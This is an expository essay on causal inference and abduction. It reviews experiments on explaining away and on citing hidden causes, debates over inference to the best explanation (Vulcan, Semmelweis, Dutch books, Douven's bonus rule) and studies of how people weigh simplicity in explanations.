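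Although judgments often move in the right direction, they usually move less than they should, according to Ambuehl and colleagues. In *Explaining away*, Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018) tested this with a set-up very similar to the barn example. A machine tosses two coins in separate rooms, and a light bulb comes on if at least one lands heads. For one group of 47 people, the first coin had a 20 per cent chance of heads and the second a 10 per cent chance. They learned that the bulb was on, then that one of the coins had landed heads, and then gave a new estimate for the other coin.

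- The first coin should have dropped by 51 percentage points. People's average estimate dropped by about 14.
- The second should have dropped by 26 points. Their average estimate dropped by about 11.

When the bulb was on and one coin had landed tails, the other must have landed heads, but this group put the probability of heads at only 78 per cent on average. With fair coins, a group of 51 people didn't explain away at all on average, though their estimates should have dropped by 17 points.

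One suggested reason is that people expect causes of the same effect to occur together. Participants in some studies consider one cause more likely when the other is present, even if they know nothing about the effect, and that would work against explaining away. This can't fully explain the shortfall in the coin experiment, because at least 81 per cent of each group correctly answered that the two tosses were independent. Liefgreen and colleagues suspect that many people took "the probability that the coin landed heads" to mean the coin's fixed bias, which a light bulb can't change. That would fit the finding that 38 per cent of the group with the biased coins and 76 per cent of the group with the fair ones never changed their estimates. So some of the shortfall in this experiment may come from how people understood the question.

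The shortfall also appears when the questions are about weather, economics and sociology rather than coins. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 48 students' answers on these topics and described their explaining away as "quite weak". Of the four older language models they tested, two explained away more strongly than the students and two did not do it at all. Cruz and colleagues suggest that people explain away less when they assume that the causes strengthen each other, or when the correct change is too small to seem important. That assumption may be quite sensible outside the laboratory, where few causes are as independent as coins.

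People can judge a possible cause more accurately when they are given a plausible explanation of how another cause could produce the same effect. In a well-known problem about mammograms, people tend to ignore how rare breast cancer is and so overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has it. They do this less if the problem mentions that harmless cysts can also produce a positive result. The usual version also mentions false positives, but doesn't give people a cause for them to consider.

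### Inferring a cause and citing it

Everyday explanation often requires both inference and selection. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, studied both in an experiment with 284 people. In one story, a contestant on a cookery show may finish a main course, a dessert, or both in time, and the judges may or may not like each dish. Participants could see which dishes the contestant finished and whether the contestant won, but not which dishes the judges liked. So there were two observed causes and two hidden ones. Other versions were about a reading group and a job interview.

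Under one rule, the contestant won if the judges liked at least one finished dish. Under the other, the contestant had to finish both dishes and the judges had to like both. Participants knew the rule and how often each event usually happened. Each saw 12 cases, covering the possible combinations of finished dishes and results, and chose one of eight statements to explain each result. Two of the eight always contradicted what they had seen.

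Suppose the judges like the main course 70 per cent of the time and the dessert 50 per cent of the time. A contestant who finished both dishes wins under the easier rule with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Given a win, the probability that the judges liked the main course is 0.7 / 0.85, or about 82 per cent, and the probability that they liked the dessert is about 59 per cent. If the contestant finished only the dessert and won, the judges must have liked it.

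The researchers' model calculates these probabilities, then uses the counterfactual effect size model to score each cause in every situation that might be the real one. It averages the scores, weighted by each situation's probability, and lowers the score of a hidden cause if that cause may not have happened. To see which parts of the model mattered, the researchers removed the inference, the selection, or both. They compared the versions on BIC, a measure of model fit on which lower is better.

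| Version of the model | BIC |
|---|---|
| Inference and selection | 10,233 |
| Selection without inference | 10,892 |
| Inference without selection | 8,522 |
| Neither | 10,174 |

Removing inference worsened the fit, as expected, but removing selection improved it a lot. The full model fit slightly worse than the one with neither part, though it still correlated at 0.74 with average choices, compared with 0.78 for the version without selection.

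The participants were still selecting causes. In 88.2 per cent of trials, they chose something that counted as a cause of the result under the researchers' simple test. When the contestant finished both dishes and won, participants also preferred the rarer of the two observed causes, as the counterfactual effect size model predicts. The model's main error was predicting that people would favour observed causes where they favoured hidden ones. It also predicted poorly in many cases where the contestant lost.

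People cited a hidden cause 61.2 per cent of the time. Four of the six statements that fitted the story were about hidden events, which makes that figure less striking, though some of the four were implausible. The comparison with the model is better evidence: the odds of citing a hidden cause were about 1.5 times as high for participants as for the model. Droop and colleagues suggest that people cite what they had to work out because this saves the listener from having to do the same. That would fit the view that people choose causes for a listener, but participants in the experiment had no listener. Another possibility is that the hidden cause simply gives more information in this story, because "The judges liked the dessert" already implies that there was a dessert.

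A later experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026), supports selection more strongly. Again, 215 people inferred hidden events from the evidence. They cited the rarer cause when the outcome needed both causes and the more common one when either was enough, the same reversal seen in games where everything is visible. Several variants of the model captured the general pattern of their choices.

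Premises 2 and 3 are therefore compatible, but it isn't safe to assume that people first work out what happened and then apply the same selection rule they would use if they had known from the start. Whether a cause was hidden seems to affect how much it is worth mentioning. The cause an explainer selects can also help the listener make inferences. In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, people tried to work out the rule for winning a game with urns. They got closer to it if someone told them which draw was "the" cause of a win than if they only saw the draws and results.

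### Coming up with hypotheses

In nearly all of these experiments, participants judged which causes on a list had occurred, and never had to think of causes such as wiring or cigarettes themselves. So the experiments are better evidence about how people weigh hypotheses than about abduction in Peirce's sense.

An exception is *Causal inference when observed and unobserved causes interact*. In two experiments, people saw a cause and an effect go together for a period, and then saw the association reverse. They inferred that some unobserved factor had changed and was altering what the cause did, even though the cause might seem to have no effect when averaged over both periods.

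Most of what we know about how people produce hypotheses in real work comes from medicine. In the 1970s, researchers asked physicians and students to think aloud while they examined people acting as patients. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that physicians thought of one or a few diagnoses early in the meeting, then collected information to confirm or refute them. Students reasoned in the same way, but the experts had better hypotheses, so the researchers didn't find the teachable expert way of reasoning they had hoped for. Success on one case also didn't predict success on another, which suggests that producing good hypotheses depends more on knowledge of the particular disease than on a general skill at abduction. Starting from a few early diagnoses is risky, because a doctor who never thinks of the right disease can't choose it, however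 carefully they compare the others. Philosophers call this the problem of the bad lot.

Scientists take longer over abduction and do more of it together. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the weekly meetings of several molecular biology laboratories. More than half of the results discussed were unexpected. The scientists usually suspected a mistake in the method first. They turned to new theories mainly when the odd result kept recurring, and they often developed these theories in discussion, adding to one another's suggestions. Either a mistake in the method or a new biological mechanism would explain a strange result, but mistakes are far more common, so it makes sense to suspect them first.

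Not everyone who finds a cause goes through hypotheses like this. According to *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, most diagnosis by family doctors is intuitive, and experienced doctors often recognise a disease before they consciously analyse its features. Some doctors seem to test hypotheses explicitly in complex cases. Premise 3 is therefore better read as a claim about cases where the cause isn't obvious. If it also covered recognition, as a very fast abduction, it would mean little more than that people get from effects to causes somehow.

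### Abduction without causes

Peirce's schema doesn't mention causes. It requires only that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and A can meet that requirement without being a cause. Someone who adds up odd numbers will find that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and may be surprised to get a square every time. This would be a matter of course if each odd number were exactly the number of dots needed to border two sides of one square and make the next. That gives them good reason to suspect that the pattern continues, and a drawing shows that it does, but the border doesn't cause the sum. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva similarly say in *Causal Explanation* that many abductive inferences, but not all, appeal to causes.

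Hypotheses about identity are another case, such as the hypothesis that Twain and Clemens are the same person. An astronomer who never sees the morning star and the evening star on the same side of the sun at once may suspect that they are one planet.

Premise 3 is only about how people find causes, so these cases don't refute it, but they do limit what counts as evidence for it. Someone who works out the rule of a game from its results has used abduction to infer a rule rather than an event that caused the results, and people could be better at inferring one than the other.

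## Inference to the best explanation and its critics

Peirce's schema concludes only that there is reason to suspect a hypothesis is true. Premise 3 is that people go further and accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Premise 4 is that this is a good enough guide to the truth. The dispute is whether explaining the evidence well makes a hypothesis more likely to be true or just more attractive.

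### The rule and its versions

Gilbert Harman gave inference to the best explanation (IBE) its name in 1965. His rule is that if one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, we may infer that it is true. Cabrera gives an example in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. A man sees a full six-pack of beer in the fridge in the morning, and that evening one bottle is missing. Aliens could have stolen it, but his wife is the only other person who lives there, so he infers that she drank it.

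Harman mentioned that one explanation might be better than another because it is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or because it explains more, but he left the details for later. Peter Lipton pointed out that if "best" means "most probable", the rule is just to infer whatever is most probable, which doesn't help someone trying to find out what that is. He therefore distinguished the *likeliest* explanation, the one most probably true, from the *loveliest*, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. For example, "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but not at all lovely, while a conspiracy theory that ties together dozens of odd facts may be lovely but is usually false.

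Lipton nevertheless claimed that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. Inference to the best explanation is worth arguing about because this claim could be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the rule. Given some evidence and a set of candidate explanations:

- infer that the best one is true;
- infer that the best one is true, provided it is good enough;
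- infer only that the best one is closer to the truth than its rivals.

The simplest version of inference to the best explanation concludes that an explanation is true because it is better than its rivals, which is a bit like inferring that someone is tall because they are the tallest person in the room. Alan Musgrave and Lipton also required the explanation to be good enough, but nobody has a clear criterion for that. Theo Kuipers defended a version that concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others. This is safer, but a doctor deciding on a treatment needs to know more than that about a diagnosis. Igor Douven and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence in 2018 that people require explanations to be good enough, at least in some contexts. Otherwise, psychologists have hardly tested which version people use.

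### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. One possible explanation was that the theory was false. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently thought it more likely that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, since the theory had been so successful elsewhere. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated it would be.

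Le Verrier later studied a similar problem in Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury is closest to the sun moves around the sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein put the difference at about 45 seconds of arc per century, or an eightieth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was orbiting even closer to the sun. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and an amateur reported seeing it cross the sun's face. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for Mercury's motion without any extra planet.

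Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, and the second time he also had Neptune as a precedent. Vulcan was a simple hypothesis that fitted the accepted theory, so requiring the explanation to be "good enough" would probably not have excluded it. The comparative version does not avoid the mistake either, because one of Vulcan's rivals, the hypothesis that Newton's theory was wrong, was true. Astronomers learned which planet was real by looking for both. The two cases show that a good explanation can be an excellent reason to search for a planet, but they give much weaker support for believing the explanation before anyone has looked.

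### Semmelweis's two clinics

Lipton's main example of successful IBE is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two clinics, and far more women died of childbed fever in the first than in the second. Semmelweis therefore asked a contrastive question: why did women die in the first clinic rather than the second?

Lipton's difference condition eliminates many hypotheses at once, because a cause present in both clinics can't explain why their death rates differed. City air might make women ill, but women in both clinics breathed it. Official commissions blamed several conditions in the first clinic, and the hospital took measures against them, but the death rate there stayed above the second clinic's.

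Semmelweis then realised that doctors and students in the first clinic were delivering babies after performing autopsies. He suspected that their hands carried material from the corpses, so he had them wash in chloride of lime. The first clinic's death rate fell below the second's. This gave him another contrast, between the first clinic before and after the washing, and he noted that the clinic had made no other change that could explain the fall.

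Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that explanation played no part in Semmelweis's inference. Semmelweis was using what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference: if two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause. Norton is right that Semmelweis didn't need to judge how lovely his hypothesis was. But if explaining an event means giving information about its causes, then finding the cause of the difference is finding its explanation. The case supports a cautious form of IBE, in which contrasts and experiments eliminate rival hypotheses. It doesn't show whether Semmelweis could have trusted an elegant hypothesis without testing it.

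### Do background facts do the real work?

Norton makes the same complaint about IBE in general. He divides the inference into two steps, and neither needs a special notion of explanation.

1. *One hypothesis does better than its rivals.* It fits the evidence, and each rival either contradicts the evidence or needs an extra assumption that has no evidence of its own. Norton calls such an assumption an "evidential debt".
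2. *The better hypothesis is the best there is.* This requires some assurance that no other hypothesis would do better, which has to come from facts about the case.

Astronomers who explained Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, still needed independent evidence that the planet existed. Einstein stressed that his own theory explained the orbit without any special hypothesis. But if astronomers had found Vulcan, they would have had the evidence they needed, as they did when they found Neptune.

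A defender of IBE can reply that we know many of the background facts through earlier inferences to the best explanation. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that there is a general rule whose strength comes from explanation alone. Norton's account also explains why the beer example is so convincing. The man knows who lives in the house and how rare burglars are, so hardly any other explanation is left. Le Verrier had no comparable list of what could disturb Mercury. Norton complains that philosophers rely too much on examples of human action, in which the right answer is obvious from the start.

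### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen's best-known objection to inference to the best explanation (IBE) is that people may just be picking the best of a bad lot. They consider very few of the possible explanations, and van Fraassen saw no reason to assume that the right one tends to be among them.

One reply is to add "none of the above" to the list, so that the list must contain the truth. For Mercury in 1859, "none of the above" would have been correct. But it makes no predictions, so it is hard to say how well it explains anything, and it would almost never be chosen as the best explanation.

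Lipton and Stathis Psillos reply that background knowledge makes the lot better than van Fraassen supposes. On Lipton's account, one filter lets through only explanations that are plausible given what we already know, and a second picks the loveliest of these. This works if the background knowledge is sound, but Cabrera describes a case in which it wasn't. To explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in particle-like units. Nearly all physicists rejected the idea for about 20 years because it conflicted with the wave theory of light. Robert Millikan, who did experiments on the effect, called Einstein's idea "reckless" in 1916.

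Cabrera answers that any method will go wrong if the background knowledge is bad enough. Bayes' rule has the same weakness, since someone who spreads their probabilities over the wrong hypotheses will end up believing one of them. So the bad lot problem limits how far anyone can trust either method, but it isn't a reason to prefer Bayes' rule to IBE.

Van Fraassen asked why we should assume that the truth is among the explanations scientists consider. In 2006 Kyle Stanford offered historical evidence that in some fields it often hasn't been. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists came to accept, which he called the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. General relativity is a good example, because nobody in 1859 could have proposed it to explain Mercury's orbit.

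This problem is serious in fundamental physics, but much less so when explaining missing beer. A mechanic diagnosing a car that won't start is somewhere in between, probably closer to the beer case, because mechanics have seen most of the ways cars fail. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible where people already know most of the possible causes.

### Can IBE justify itself?

Richard Boyd offered a general defence of IBE in the 1980s. Scientists use accepted theories to design experiments and interpret results, and their methods keep producing more successful theories. Boyd argued that the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are at least roughly true. Since scientists arrived at most of those theories by IBE, he concluded that IBE must be reliable.

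Critics pointed out that this argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. Psillos replied that it isn't viciously circular, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. It only uses the rule it defends, he argued, and using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this reply by imagining scientists who always infer the *worst* explanation. Their theories fail badly. The worst explanation of those failures is that their method is reliable, so their rule leads them to conclude that it is. This argument is absurd, but it uses the rule it defends, just as Boyd's does. Psillos excludes it by also requiring that we have no reason to distrust the rule. A critic can then ask whether Vulcan is a reason to distrust IBE. Psillos also suggests that Boyd's argument may only be meant to reassure people who already accept IBE, which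 makes it much less useful for defending premise 4.

A simpler defence is to count successes. Each time someone infers an explanation and later confirms it by other means, as with Neptune, we get some evidence that the method works. This isn't circular, but the count has to include failures, and people tell the story of Neptune far more often than that of Vulcan. Each field also needs its own count, since a good record in car repair is little evidence that the method works in cosmology.

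### A bonus for the best explanation

Many philosophers now discuss IBE in terms of degrees of belief. Bayes' rule uses only priors and likelihoods. To let explanation count for something extra, van Fraassen described a rule that gives the best explanation a bonus, though he did so in order to criticise it. Douven later developed and defended it. The rule has three steps:

1. For each hypothesis, multiply its prior by its likelihood, as in Bayes' rule.
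2. Add a bonus to the result for the hypothesis that explains the evidence best.
3. Divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. (This is called normalising.)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. Urn A contains six black balls and four white ones, and urn B contains four black and six white. They draw a ball from the chosen urn, and it is black. Each urn had a prior of 0.5, and the likelihoods are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

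| | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New probability by Bayes' rule | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
| With a bonus of 0.1 for A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| New probability with the bonus | 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33 |

The rule is the same as Bayes' rule when the bonus is zero. Any other bonus makes people more confident in the best explanation than Bayes' rule allows.

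### How to lose money by explaining

Van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows the bonus rule can be led into a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Such a series is called a *Dutch book*, and the argument goes back to David Lewis. In the two-urn example, Anna uses the bonus rule and a bookmaker knows this.

1. Before the draw, Anna sells the bookmaker two tickets for £60 each. One pays £100 if the urn is A, with a refund if the ball is white. The other pays £100 if the urn is B, with a refund if the ball is black. She thinks both prices are fair, because she gives urn A a 60 per cent chance *if* the ball is black, and urn B the same chance if it is white.
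2. The ball is black, so Anna refunds the £60 for the B ticket. The bonus rule now makes her 67 per cent confident in urn A. She therefore thinks £66.67 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the urn is A, and the bookmaker sells her one.
3. The two A tickets cancel out, whichever urn it is. Anna received £60 and paid £66.67, so she has lost £6.67.

If the ball is white, she loses the same amount on urn B. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would value the ticket at £60 before and after the draw and lose nothing.

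One of Douven's replies is that Anna's loss depends on how she decides whether to bet as well as on how she changes her beliefs. If she looks ahead, she can see what the bookmaker is planning and refuse the first bets. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why the probability she assigns to urn A, given a black ball, should be 60 per cent before the draw and 67 per cent after it.

In *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, Pettigrew (2021), who defends Bayes' rule, describes another reply. Anna can choose different priors so that Bayes' rule itself gives her the probabilities she wants, which leaves the bookmaker nothing to exploit. But to reach 67 per cent this way while treating the two urns alike, she would have to believe that urn A yields a black ball two times in three, even though she knows that six of its ten balls are black.

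Douven's most interesting reply, in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (2020), is that a risk of losing money can be worth taking. He compares it to eating in restaurants, which predictably costs more than cooking at home, but which we do because we get something in return. He argues that the bonus rule offers speed in return for the risk.

### Faster but less careful

To show this, Douven simulated tosses of a coin whose chance of landing heads was 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. All 11 possibilities had the same prior. After each toss, the bonus of 0.05 went to the possibility closest to the share of heads so far. He ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each kind of coin, and recorded when each rule first gave the true possibility a probability above 0.9. This most often happened around the 100th toss with the bonus rule, but usually took well over 100 tosses with Bayes'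 rule.

The bonus often goes to a false hypothesis early on. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of exactly five heads is about 25 per cent, so the bonus goes to a false hypothesis about 75 per cent of the time. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises people for giving a high probability to something false or a low one to something true. The bonus rule scored worse on average for most coins, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

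Whether speed is worth some accuracy depends on the situation, so he also simulated an intensive care unit. Each doctor received one test result at a time, while the patient's chance of dying rose. When a doctor became more than 90 per cent confident in a diagnosis, they treated the patient. The right treatment lowered the chance of death and the wrong one raised it. The simulation began with 200 doctors: 50 used Bayes' rule, 50 used the bonus rule, and 100 used two other rules that reward explanatory power. After each doctor had seen 100 patients, the simulation kept and copied the better half of the doctors, and it repeated this for 100 generations.

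Over 100 runs, the doctors who used Bayes' rule consistently died out, and users of the bonus rule were the most common survivors. But the surviving bonuses averaged only about 0.01, while the starting ones ranged up to 0.25. Early on, the number of doctors using the bonus rule fell sharply, and in some runs they disappeared. So these results support a small bonus for explaining well but also show that a large one is dangerous.

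They may not support even that. A review of Douven's book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the bonus rule works like Bayes' rule with a lower threshold for drawing conclusions. This can't be exactly right, since each bonus also affects the next prior, but the main point seems correct. Every simulated doctor had to wait for 90 per cent confidence. A real doctor using Bayes' rule could act at 80 per cent if the patient was getting worse, which would save time without changing the doctor's beliefs about the diagnosis.

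The reviewer also doubts that the bonus has much to do with explanation. None of the 11 hypotheses about the coin is simpler or broader than the others. They differ only in how well they fit the tosses, which Bayes' rule already takes into account. A better test would use hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well but differ in loveliness.

Douven has a stronger case against another argument for Bayes' rule, that it makes our beliefs as accurate as possible. Its defenders have proved only that it gives the best *expected* accuracy after the next piece of evidence, judged by our current beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the expectation can be wrong too. Douven mentions a survey of 125 academics about prostate cancer screening, which found no correlation between the accuracy of people's beliefs and how closely they followed Bayesian principles. That doesn't support the bonus rule,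 but it does show that being consistent doesn't make up for being poorly informed.

### Explanation inside Bayes' rule

Lipton thought that inference to the best explanation was compatible with Bayesianism. Bayes' rule doesn't determine priors, and it often doesn't determine likelihoods either. He proposed that people use explanatory considerations to set them. They would give a higher prior to a "lovely" hypothesis, meaning one that would provide a lot of understanding if it were true, and then update by Bayes' rule as usual. Since they wouldn't add a bonus for explanatory quality when updating, they wouldn't be exposed to a Dutch book.

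Sometimes explanation could affect only the prior. Pettigrew's example is the choice between the hypothesis that the external world exists and the hypothesis that a powerful deceiver produces all our experiences. Both predict the same experiences, so no evidence can favour one over the other. Anyone who prefers the external world hypothesis because it explains those experiences better must give it a higher prior.

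The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about this proposal. On the usual Bayesian view, any consistent set of priors is allowed. A neighbour who cares nothing about explanation might happen to give the best explanations even higher priors than you do, and it isn't clear what they would have to change to follow Lipton's advice. A more modest version is that thinking about explanations helps people estimate probabilities they don't know. Someone who has no statistics on how often a worn belt makes a car squeal can still see how it would, and so judge that a squeal is fairly likely if the belt is worn. This is useful, but it gives no reason to rely on explanation when better estimates are available.

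William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatoriness is no evidence at all. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and X the fact that H would explain O if both were true. They claim that once we know O, learning X makes no difference:

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O)

Suppose medical records show that 60 per cent of people with a certain rash have recently touched a certain plant. A new patient has the rash, so the probability that they touched the plant is 60 per cent. The doctor then learns that touching the plant causes the rash. This explains the pattern in the records, but the probability that the patient touched the plant is still 60 per cent, because the records already reflect the plant's effect.

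Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that explanation can make a probability more stable without changing it. A doctor who knows how the plant causes the rash has less reason to revise the probability after a few odd cases. The example is also limited because the doctor started with exactly the right statistics, which people trying to explain something usually don't have. If the doctor had no records, learning that the plant causes the rash would be a very good reason to suspect the plant. Roche and Sober seem to be right about cases in which the probabilities are already known, but people need IBE least in those cases.

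### Urns, juries and imagined explanations

None of these arguments shows what people do. *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach, 2015) describes an experiment designed to find out. Each of 26 participants saw two urns, one with 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and the other with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it one at a time without putting any back. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far, and then how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn.

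Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each urn after each draw. If the first ball is black, for example, the probability of the first urn is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.375), or about 67 per cent. Douven and Schupbach found that a statistical model using only these correct probabilities accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Adding people's ratings of the explanations raised this to 90 per cent. The model with the ratings was also better by more than 120 points on AIC, a measure that penalises extra predictors. A gap of 10 points is already large.

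In *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?*, Douven (2020) tested the possible objection that people were trying to follow Bayes' rule and making random mistakes. Douven added different amounts of random error to the Bayesian model, but none brought it close to the models that included explanation ratings. *The role of explanatory considerations in updating*, another 2015 paper by Douven and Schupbach, reports three experiments that support the same conclusion.

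It is less certain that the explanations influenced people's probability judgments. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that participants may have rated an explanation as good just because it seemed plausible. If so, the two ratings would correlate because both measured how plausible the explanation seemed. People also rated the explanations immediately before giving a probability, and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. The reviewer suggests asking people why one explanation is better. Varying the explanations while keeping the probabilities fixed would be a more direct test.

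Even if explanation did influence people, that wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Douven re-analysed the data in 2016 and found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to have more accurate beliefs about the urn. This is surprising, because Bayes' rule gave the right probabilities in this experiment. One possible reason is that people in such tasks often adjust their beliefs too little, so favouring the better explanation would bring them closer to the right answer. If so, giving weight to explanation helped to correct that error, and it might make beliefs less accurate in people who don't make it.

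In other studies, explanation seems to mislead people. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors were more likely to judge a defendant guilty when the evidence came in an order that made it easy to build a story of the crime. The facts were the same in any order, so the ease of telling a story gave no extra reason to convict. In a study by Bénédicte Bes and colleagues, people relied on information about what caused what and ignored the statistics in front of them.

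Derek Koehler's 1991 survey of research found a related effect, that when people can explain why something might happen, they tend to overestimate the chance that it will. Imagining how a friend's new restaurant could succeed makes success feel more likely, even though it gives no new information about the restaurant. It also doesn't bring to mind the ways the restaurant could fail.

The urn experiment seems to differ from Koehler's finding in that its participants had to rate both hypotheses every time, whereas someone who imagines why a restaurant will succeed considers only one. Harman's rule requires a comparison with the alternatives, so a person who believes the first good explanation that comes to mind isn't following it. If people make this mistake in practice, asking them to explain the opposite outcome as well should reduce their overconfidence.

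## Simplicity and other marks of a good explanation

Inference to the best explanation is only as reliable as people's sense of what makes an explanation "best". Philosophers and psychologists call the features that make one explanation better than another *explanatory virtues*, and four of them matter most here. In a 1993 experiment, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall used the example of Cheryl, who is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach.

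- *Simplicity*: the explanation uses few causes. Pregnancy is one cause. Glandular fever, a stomach virus and giving up exercise are three.
- *Breadth*, or scope: it accounts for many of the facts. Pregnancy could account for all three symptoms, but giving up exercise might account only for the weight gain.
- *Coherence with background knowledge*: it agrees with what we already believe. Pregnancy is a poor explanation if Cheryl is 70.
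- *Fit*: the facts are what we would expect if the explanation were true. This is what Bayes' rule calls the likelihood.

Three of these marks have a fairly clear connection to truth. A hypothesis that covers more of the facts, or fits them better, makes the evidence as a whole more probable, and one that agrees with well-supported beliefs deserves a higher prior. The connection is less obvious for simplicity, which is the subject of most of the experiments. Read and Marcus-Newhall's participants preferred pregnancy, the single cause, but they may not have chosen it because it was simpler. They also estimated that it was more likely than the three separate causes occurring together.

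### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tried to separate simplicity from probability by asking students to choose the most satisfying explanation for a fictional alien's symptoms. Treda, one of 750 aliens on the planet Zorg, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom.

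When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. Many said, reasonably, that it was more probable. If all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than to have a particular two.

In the second experiment, 144 students also read how many aliens had each disease. There were eight sets of numbers, with 18 students for each. About 50 aliens always had the disease that causes both symptoms, but the other two diseases could be much more common. In the most extreme condition, 610 aliens had one of them and 620 had the other:

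1. The probability of the single disease is 50/750, or about 0.067.
2. If the other two diseases are independent, the probability of having both is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 0.672.
3. Dividing 0.672 by 0.067 gives about 10.

So about 504 aliens on Zorg have both common diseases, and only 50 have the single rare one. Treda is about ten times as likely to have the two common diseases as the rare one. Yet 39 per cent of students in this condition chose the single disease, and 71 per cent did so across all eight conditions.

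In a third experiment, 108 students saw the same proportions in screens of aliens, some of whom tested positive, without ever seeing a total.

| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens with each of the other two | Expected number with both | Chose the single disease (read the totals) | Chose the single disease (saw the cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 50 | 195 and 214 | 56 | 89% | 59% |
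| 50 | 250 and 220 | 73 | 61% | not tested |
| 50 | 268 and 280 | 100 | 67% | 56% |
| 50 | 610 and 620 | 504 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo concluded that people take the frequencies into account but start with a higher prior for the simpler explanation. To estimate how much higher, she compared the group's choices with Bayesian probabilities, assuming that people choose each explanation about as often as it is likely to be true. An unbiased group would then choose the single disease a third of the time when the pair was twice as probable. If people start out thinking the single disease is four times as likely as the frequencies imply, the odds become 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1 in its favour, and they would choose it 67 per cent of the time, as the students did. Over all eight conditions, the best estimate of this factor was about four (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For the students who saw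 individual cases, it was only about two.

The factor of four describes the group as a whole and may not describe any individual student. In the most extreme condition, it predicts that 29 per cent will choose the single disease, which is lower than the actual figure. Each student answered only once, so the data can't rule out that some multiplied the frequencies while others ignored them.

The preference was also much weaker when people were given the result of the multiplication. In a fourth experiment with 48 students, 250 aliens had one of the common diseases and 220 had the other. One group also read that about 73 aliens had both, and only 17 per cent of that group chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of the students who had worked from the separate totals. A second group didn't get the extra figure, but was asked for the most *likely* explanation instead of the most satisfying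 one. In this group, 46 per cent chose the single disease, and those who did were more likely than the rest to get a similar multiplication problem wrong. So people may partly be using simplicity in place of a calculation they can't do, or don't think of doing.

Choosing the simple explanation may also have changed what people remembered. About 7 per cent of the aliens had the single disease. Among students who had seen cases in which the pair was twice as probable, those who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent for those who chose the pair. Someone who misremembers the evidence will find it harder to correct the mistake later.

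### Which causes count

How simple an explanation is can depend on whether we count all its causes or only the unexplained ones. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. These two problems may have arisen separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation with depression has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only one of them unexplained.

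In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo tested whether people judge an explanation's simplicity by its total number of causes (*node simplicity*) or its number of unexplained causes (*root simplicity*). In their first experiment, 36 people learned about alien diseases arranged in one of two ways. In the "chain", disease H can cause disease T, which causes the symptoms. In the "diamond", H can cause both T and M, and the symptoms appear only if an alien has both T and M. T and M can also arise without H.

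| Explanation | Causes | Unexplained causes | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: T arose by itself | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Chain: H caused T | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Diamond: T and M arose separately | 2 | 2 | 17% |
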